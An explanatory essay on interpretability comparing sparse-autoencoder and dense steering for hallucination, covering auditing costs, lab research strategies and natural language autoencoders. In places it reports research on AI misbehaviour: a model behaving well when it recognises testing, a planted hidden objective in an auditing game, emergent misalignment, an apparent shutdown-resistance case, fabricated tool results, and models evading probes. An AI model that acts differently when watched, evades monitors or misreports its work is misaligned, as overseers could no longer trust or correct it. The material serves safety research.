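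A developer could run the same diagnostics on a sparse edit, so a fair comparison would include them for both methods. The sparse edit's remaining advantages would then be that it is simple to describe and its origin is easier to check. A reviewer can confirm that the vector in the running system matches a column of a public file, whereas checking the origin of a mean-difference vector requires obtaining the two sets of examples and recalculating the vector.

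Researchers can also build up evidence about a public feature. Several groups have studied feature 11898, and a new developer can start from their results, including the unfavourable ones. A company's private vector has no such history. But this advantage comes from publication, and researchers could do the same for a public library of dense vectors.

Premise 5 is therefore too strong. Dense steering with diagnostics can provide most of the same knowledge, and the missing knowledge is more about the edit's simplicity and origin than its effects.

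### When the audit is worth the extra false answers

Premise 6 depends on how much risk a labelled edit removes and how many more false answers it allows. Researchers have not measured that reduction in risk for any steering edit, so the example below uses invented numbers to show how large it would need to be.

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a month, and 80,000 (8 per cent) are false with sparse steering, compared with 60,000 (6 per cent) with dense steering. Choosing sparse steering results in 20,000 more false answers a month, so the benefit of being able to audit it has to be at least as great as the harm from those answers.

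The main benefit of the audit would be to prevent a serious side effect from going undetected. Let N be the number of answers a month, r_s and r_d the rates of false answers under sparse and dense steering, and D the cost of an undetected side effect, measured in false answers. If the audit lowers the monthly probability of such a side effect by Δp, the sparse edit is the better choice when

Δp × D > N(r_s − r_d)

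If an undetected side effect would be as bad as a million false answers, Δp must exceed 20,000/1,000,000, or two percentage points. For example, the sparse edit would have to reduce the monthly risk from 5 per cent to below 3 per cent.

The starting risk matters as much as the size of the reduction. If behavioural tests and SAE diagnostics had already brought the risk under dense steering down to 1.5 per cent, even a sparse edit with no risk would lower it by only 1.5 points, less than the two points needed. Each improvement in testing for dense edits therefore weakens the argument from auditability.

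The required reduction also depends on the use. The figures in this table are invented. Each use has a million answers a month and 20,000 extra false answers under sparse steering.

| Use | Cost of an undetected side effect, in false answers | Reduction in monthly risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 1,000,000 | 2 percentage points |
| Trivia game | 10,000 | More than 100 points, so impossible |
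| Medical advice given directly to patients | 100,000 | 20 points |
| Medical drafts checked by doctors | 50,000,000 | 0.04 points |

In the trivia game, a false answer does little harm, but so does almost anything else the model could plausibly do wrong, so the developer should choose the edit with fewer false answers. The two medical uses show that high stakes do not always favour the auditable edit. When patients receive the answers directly, each false answer can cause serious harm, so 20,000 more of them a month weighs heavily against the auditable edit. When doctors check every draft for factual errors, they catch most false answers, so each one does much less harm on average. A side effect they are not looking for, such as a tendency to leave out warnings about drug interactions, could do far more damage. The result therefore depends on how harmful a side effect is relative to a false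 answer. If both became ten times as harmful, the required reduction would stay the same.

The calculation can also include needless abstentions. If the sparse edit makes the general assistant decline 10,000 more questions that it could have answered correctly, and each counts as a fifth of a false answer, the total rises to the equivalent of 22,000 false answers and the required reduction rises to 2.2 points.

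A developer would have to estimate the difference in false answers carefully. In a test with 1,000 separate questions for each edit, rates of 8 per cent with sparse steering and 6 per cent with the other edit would give a difference of two percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 4.2. For the general assistant, that interval would range from 2,000 fewer false answers a month under sparse steering to 42,000 more.

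Estimating Δp is harder. One way is to multiply the probability that an edit has a serious side effect by the additional chance that a reviewer finds it because the edit is sparse. If 5 per cent of edits cause serious harm in a given month, the chance of finding the problem must rise by 40 percentage points to cut the risk by two percentage points. The best tool in *AuditBench* raised the agent's success rate by 22.5 points over ordinary chat. That was a different task, but a similar improvement here would cut the monthly risk by 1.1 points. The tool also worked without SAEs, so a developer could use it just as well on a model with a dense edit.

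## How interpretability teams have invested since 2024

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. The team had built Gemma Scope, which supplied many of the features discussed so far. In a post explaining the decision, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described an experiment in which SAE features did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

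That experiment tested detection in a model's activations and did not involve steering. A team can stop using SAEs to steer or monitor a model and still use them to search it for anything unexpected, so each organisation's decisions are easier to understand when these uses are considered separately.

### DeepMind's probing experiment

The DeepMind researchers wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about and where SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safeguards. A linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features to pick up fewer of these patterns, and so to work better on jailbreaks that were not in its training examples.

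The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset, harmless ones from another, and four jailbreaks. Some prompts looked harmful but were innocent, for example because they asked only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test examples used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and new innocent instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

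The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that its Gemma Scope SAEs lacked features specific to chat, because their training text did not include the chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on such replies closed only about half the performance gap between the SAE probes and the dense probe.

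The researchers also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Performance dropped by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of example but by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks. Some of the information that made the dense probe robust was therefore in the reconstruction error, which a steering edit built only from features would also leave out.

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE had failed to learn one. Either way, a linear probe found a useful direction, but the SAE did not.

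The SAEs did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a question-mark detector, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. The dense probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

The team found the probing result disheartening but did not think it justified a change of direction on its own. It also considered poor results elsewhere, including those from AxBench on steering and from attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They still recommended SAEs for debugging puzzling behaviour and generating hypotheses, and thought future research should study why SAEs fail at practical tasks instead of pursuing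 slightly better reconstructions.

### Whether probing was a fair test

Samuel Marks, who had led the auditing game with a hidden objective, objected in the comments to the choice of task. He argued that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations completely into human concepts, might not give sparse probes any advantage on new data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts.

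Marks thought it would be fairer to let a person read the features' labels and rule some of them out. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but relied partly on gender. They removed the features related to gender, without needing labelled data that isolated gender from profession. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task had been easier than he expected.

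Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large gap between SAEs and linear probes counts against SAEs if the case for them rests on practical usefulness. He also stressed that probing was only one reason for the decision.

Their disagreement is partly about what interpretability is for. Marks expects most of its value to come from overseeing a model's reasoning when nobody has data that isolates the part they want to change. Another commenter doubts that such cases would be common if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

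Anyone can write questions about famous and invented people and fit a mean-difference vector to them, so Marks's defence of SAEs gives little support to sparse steering for reducing hallucination about unknown entities. The defence may apply better to side effects, since a developer cannot collect examples of a problem nobody has thought of.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the large comparison of classifiers that Peng and colleagues discuss, appeared at about the same time. It tested probes with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but combining them with ordinary probes did not consistently beat combining ordinary probes alone.

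Kantamneni and colleagues also examined the claim that SAEs are good for finding flaws in datasets. In one dataset with many wrong labels, a single SAE feature was about as accurate as the official labels at identifying grammatical sentences. But they got similar results without SAEs, for example by running a dense probe over ordinary text and reading the passages it scored highest. This is evidence about discovery as well as detection, and it suggests that a team can sometimes inspect a dense direction without an SAE.

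Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both studies, so the two results are not fully independent. A team at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse when it used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues found that this method helped little on their own task, and they suspected that a dense probe with an attention mechanism would do as well.

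### Three bets on sparse autoencoders

An organisation that invests in SAEs may be betting on any of three uses, and each has its own standard of success.

| Use | What would count as success | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A readable edit changes behaviour as much as a dense vector and does no more damage | AxBench and the comparisons on hallucination |
| Monitoring | A detector built from features catches cases that a linear probe misses | The probing studies by Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues |
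| Discovery | Features lead to a true finding that cheaper methods would have missed | Auditing experiments, and problems found in real models and datasets |

Evidence about one use of sparse features often reveals little about another. Galeone and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that cleanly detected invented entities but had no effect on refusals, so a feature can be good for monitoring and useless for steering. The DeepMind probing result is similarly weak evidence about steering.

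DeepMind had tested steering earlier, with mixed results. Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs* (2024) used GPT-2 XL, an older model, and started from published dense vectors. One was the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". The strongest SAE feature on "Anger" was clearly about anger, and steering with that feature alone produced more angry text than the dense vector did at the same level of damage to the model's predictions.

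The second vector was meant to make the model talk about weddings. Conmy and Nanda passed the activations behind it through an SAE and kept only the features they could interpret, including several for the word "weddings". This edit was worse than the dense vector in every respect. They greatly improved an SAE-based edit by including features from the contrasting prompt, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", but were not sure why this mattered so much. They also improved the original dense vector by removing two features that fired on spaces.

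The hand-picked list of features steered worst, although a reviewer would have approved it most readily because every label on it made sense. The experiment was small, and Conmy and Nanda were not impressed by the SAE's quality. Still, the experiment's most useful readable features were those they extracted from a dense vector, an approach that later methods such as SAE-RSV developed further.

### DeepMind after the change

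The team set out a broader strategy at the end of 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now wanted each project to have a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal. It also wanted researchers to try prompting, probes and simple steering before more elaborate methods.

According to the strategy, the team measured the wrong thing in its 2024 work on SAEs. Researchers had competed to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. They learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. They concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that once researchers know what they want to study, building a dataset for it works better than using an SAE.

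*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes the work on known and unknown entities among its examples of discovery. According to the paper, this work mattered more as evidence that SAEs can reveal unexpected structure than for what it taught about hallucination. The best-known feature for reducing hallucination therefore came from research that its sponsors value mainly for discovery.

The strategy's main example of steering came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a dense vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAE features did not beat the dense vector. The comparison covers only one behaviour in one model, but it is a rare one from a real audit, where the people choosing the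 method needed it to work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the new strategy, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for testing research against concrete safety goals.

Supporters of the strategy admit that it has a drawback, since undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. Members of the team disagree about how much undirected research to do. Poor results on current tasks also don't rule out that a better dictionary could steer well.

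Later in December 2025, the same team released a much larger collection of SAEs, described in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The collection covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and some of its dictionaries have about a million features. It addresses some weaknesses the team had found earlier. Every SAE trained on a base model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, and the training discourages features that fire on a large share of tokens, because such features are often hard to interpret.

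McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they trained the *Gemma Scope 2* collection in response to a surge of research on how models work internally. They recommend some of its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for steering and for analysing directions that researchers have found by other means. The collection also includes transcoders, which are related networks that use sparse features to imitate part of a model's computation instead of rebuilding an activation. Google DeepMind (2025) hoped the collection would speed up practical interventions against hallucinations, jailbreaks and sycophancy.

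This release did not reverse the March decision. Google DeepMind repeated that fundamental research on SAEs remained a low priority and offered the collection as a tool for other researchers. Once an SAE has been trained, outside groups can test its features with few resources, so publishing SAEs can make sense even for a lab that doesn't base its own research on them.

By July 2026, the team had moved most of its effort away from SAEs. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team had tried SAEs on various practical tasks and found mainly negative results. It had since worked on probes for Gemini and helped put safeguards against misuse into production. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

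The team was also investigating why models misbehave and building agents that compare versions of a model. In one investigation, a model that seemed to resist being shut down turned out to have received ambiguous instructions. The researchers learned this by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt, without using its activations.

Probes have weaknesses too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a probe may be biased towards the contexts in its training examples, a model may represent one concept in several directions, and a model could evade a probe by spreading the concept out. The last two problems also affect a monitor built on one SAE feature. The DeepMind experiment tested its probe in new contexts but not on a model that had learned to evade it.

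### Anthropic's features and dense vectors

Anthropic has continued to invest in sparse features, mostly for discovery and monitoring. Its best-known work on hallucination is part of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues in March 2025. They used transcoder features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to familiar and unfamiliar names. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, which shows how features raise or lower the activation of features at later stages of the computation.

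Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Jordan played and asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. The model seems to decline to answer by default. Features associated with being unable to answer become active when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Nothing suppressed them for Batkin, so the model said it did not know. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

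The circuit also suggests that some hallucinations happen when a familiar name switches off the default even though the model does not know the fact it needs. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he had not written.

This is more useful than a label alone because a developer can use it to decide what to test. Half-familiar names should cause more trouble than completely unknown ones, and a developer can check this whether the eventual edit is sparse or dense. The account may not hold for Gemma 2 2B, where Che and Li found that removing the unknown-entity feature's natural value at one token hardly reduced abstention. Attribution graphs also describe individual prompts, so researchers need further experiments to show how often the model uses the same circuit.

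Anthropic soon began to use such methods in audits before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a fine-tuned copy of a model that answers questions in ordinary language about activations placed in its prompt.

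Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's internal activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of that assessment, reports that an automated system checked samples of training transcripts for SAE features related to reward hacking, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

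Anthropic is betting that features will be useful for monitoring, although the DeepMind experiment is evidence against that use. The two teams used features differently. DeepMind had thousands of labelled examples of one known problem. A system that scans training runs has to detect many problems at once, some without good examples, and a person can review whatever it flags. A feature that misses half the cases could still be useful there. Anthropic's results don't show whether a set of linear probes would have caught more.

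In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson explain why SAEs are awkward to use. An SAE works on one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of the features concern grammar or particular words and have nothing to do with safety.

One approach is to average the activations over a whole conversation turn and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the averages. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The strongest features from the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the SAE trained on averages was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

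A judging model preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74 per cent accuracy compared with 95 per cent for ordinary features. Averaged features may give a reviewer a better first impression of what an edit has changed, but they leave out much of the detail.

Anthropic often uses dense vectors to change a model's behaviour during an audit. For Opus 4.6, its researchers subtracted the activations on a control prompt from those on a matched prompt stating that the model was being tested, then steered with the difference at every layer. Its persona vectors, described earlier, are also dense. Anthropic's practice is therefore already close to what Peng and colleagues recommend, which is to use features for investigation and dense vectors for control.

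### OpenAI, Goodfire and academic groups

OpenAI has used SAEs to explain misaligned behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), its researchers studied why fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They compared SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training. One feature that became much more active was associated with morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

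Adding this feature's direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. This is a success for discovery, since researchers used the feature to form an explanation they could test. It is also encouraging for steering with SAE features, because the broad effect of the edit matched the feature's label. The result doesn't show that the feature would steer better than a dense vector built from the same models.

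Goodfire, an interpretability company, has looked for practical uses in areas including biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease and materials discovery. In February 2026 it published *Features as Rewards*, by Prasad and colleagues, which uses information from a model's activations as a training reward to reduce hallucinations. Like CASAL, this method changes the model's weights, so its success would not make sparse steering more attractive.

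Academic researchers, including Arad and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen, have done much to sustain work on steering by finding better ways to choose features. Both groups used public dictionaries, which shows how much outside research depends on releases such as Gemma Scope. More dictionaries are becoming available. AI Beat reports that Alibaba's Qwen team has published SAEs for Qwen3 models under the name Qwen-Scope.

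### Explanations in plain language

The strongest competitor to SAEs for discovery arrived in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn an activation into a short passage of English. Subhash Kantamneni, one of its main authors at Anthropic, had led the critical study of SAE probes.

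A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser reads an activation h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average error

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, the method replaces the SAE's learned dictionary with ordinary English. Nobody has to label thousands of features afterwards.

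The formula rewards explanations that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both parts on summaries written by another Claude model and then penalise large departures from that style. The finished NLAs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of the auditing game with a hidden objective. An AI agent with an NLA found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed individual oddities in the model's behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the common reason behind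 them.

The comparison favours NLAs in one respect. The researchers trained both tools on general text, but they built the NLA from the misaligned model itself, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about its objective. A real auditor could do the same, so the advantage is genuine, but it is not evidence that English is a better code than a dictionary. When the agent could search only the documents from the first training stage, which included those that had planted the objective, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it looked mainly at the later stages, and the NLA raised its success rate.

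NLA explanations can also be false. One included the false statement that the text mentioned a white jacket. False statements about a model's reasoning are harder to check than those about the text, which are easy to check. The researchers trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens, and look for independent confirmation. NLAs also need a lot of compute because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read. Anthropic considers this impractical for monitoring a model throughout training, and SAE features still need much less compute for that purpose.

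For the argument from auditability, the most important experiment with NLAs is a small one on steering. Opus 4.6 was completing the "grab it" couplet described earlier, and the NLA's explanation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse and cheese, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference:

Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

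At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending on "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd text. But Δ is a dense vector with an English description, so a reviewer could read the two explanations to see what the developer meant to change. If this method became reliable, named features would lose their main advantage over dense vectors.

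NLAs can also describe dense vectors that someone else has made. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added mean-difference vectors for 58 concepts to the activations of Qwen3-8B and checked whether the NLA's explanations mentioned the right concept. The explanations did so more reliably when the NLA could read many layers instead of one. Training the NLA to make fewer false claims also made it less sensitive to the added vectors.

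Bazzani and Mossing also tested a behavior close to hallucination. They gave the model office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Explanations of the model's activations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that it represented the result as invented. NLAs could therefore help distinguish deliberate invention from honest error. But the scores varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

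Results on every test improved during the first 100 training steps, but some then got worse with further training, even as reconstruction kept improving. SAE researchers also found in 2024 that better reconstruction was a poor predictor of usefulness.

Plain-language explanations have yet to solve the reviewer's central problem, predicting what a change will do. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who tested whether several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, helped predict if a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. None did better than reading the transcript alone. The test covered only changes to prompts, and the effects of steering may be easier or harder to predict.
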